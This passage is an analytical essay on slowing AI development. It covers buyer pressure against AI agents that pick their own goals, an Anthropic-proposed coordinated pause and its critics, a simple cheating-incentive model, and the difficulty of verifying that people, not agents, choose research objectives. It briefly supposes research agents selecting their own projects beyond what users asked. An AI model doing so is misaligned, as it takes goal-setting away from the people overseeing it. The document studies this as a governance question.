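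Genewein and colleagues write that large accidents, or near misses that people take seriously, could shift public opinion, change liability law and make further scaling commercially impossible even where it was technically easy. But they also point to competition between companies and between countries, which tends to favour those who adopt a powerful technology and sideline those who refuse it. Strict rules in one country may also push development to another country.

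Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the danger of many copies failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Buyers put steadier pressure on developers to leave the choice of goals to people. A company that buys a programming assistant wants the program it asked for, so an assistant that picks its own projects is a bad product. Drexler goes further and treats human guidance as a source of value in product design.

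Pressure from buyers is weakest where it would help most, on the research agents that a laboratory uses itself. These agents often run on models that no customer has seen, and nobody outside the laboratory can refuse to buy them. The people who would notice unpredictable behavior also benefit from the agents' speed. If companies keep their best research models for themselves, as half of the interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer expected, buyers will have even less influence over how those models work.

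### A coordinated pause

If a laboratory that slows down loses only relative to faster rivals, an agreement among all of them would remove much of the pressure. Anthropic discussed such an agreement in its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself and, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), said it would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions. The essay proposed a global agreement on how to slow down and a way to verify that everyone complies, according to a Chinese news report by 杨, *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*. The pause would give society and alignment research time to catch up. Anthropic compared the task to negotiating nuclear arms treaties but thought it would be harder, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. It also warned that anyone who carried on while others paused might take the lead.

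Critics doubted the company's motives. 杨 points out that on the day the essay appeared, Daniela Amodei told a technology conference that public markets suit a business as expensive as training AI. The investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic's leaders of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that would protect the company from competitors, and warned that this could suppress cheaper open models. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay fascinating, potentially scary and "also great marketing". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described the company's warnings about self-improvement as a way to position itself as the responsible laboratory, but said this made the admission no less real. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that the aim had always been to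 "tell the whole story", including the benefits.

These criticisms affect how much can be inferred about Anthropic from its offer, but they don't settle whether a pause would work, because a self-interested company can still make a sound proposal. A company that supports a pause only if everyone else joins gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 as meaning that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

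Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the company is already holding back somewhat. In an interview that Huamani quotes, he compared AI's help with research to a machine that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour go at 200. He said Anthropic had chosen about 90 and was using the rest of the gain to build the model properly. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which would put the speed nearer 120, with a range of 78 to 180. Either way, a laboratory that gains a great deal of speed from AI can give up some of it to let people decide and still go faster than it used to.

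A pause needs verification because secret progress would be so valuable. Suppose a company would gain 10 points by carrying on undetected and lose 30 if caught. With a chance q of detection, cheating pays when

10 × (1 − q) > 30 × q

which is true whenever q is below 25 per cent. Better inspection or a heavier penalty would change the answer, but a company that expects a decisive lead may put the gain far above 10.

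The agreement would also have to specify which activities must stop. If it covered only large training runs, laboratories could keep looking for better methods in small experiments. After a year of progress at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first large run would get three times as much out of the same chips.

An agreement to keep goal selection with people would be harder still to verify. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much power a data centre uses, but they can't tell from either figure who chose an experiment's objective. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, and were split on whether such limits were a good idea. One company researcher called verifying compliance "a nightmare", and another participant worried that a limit set too early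 would block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

Almost all of them favoured transparency, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its AI research. These reports could include the company's records of who proposed and approved each research objective. A company could falsify these records, but evaluators working inside it could check them against the agents' logs.
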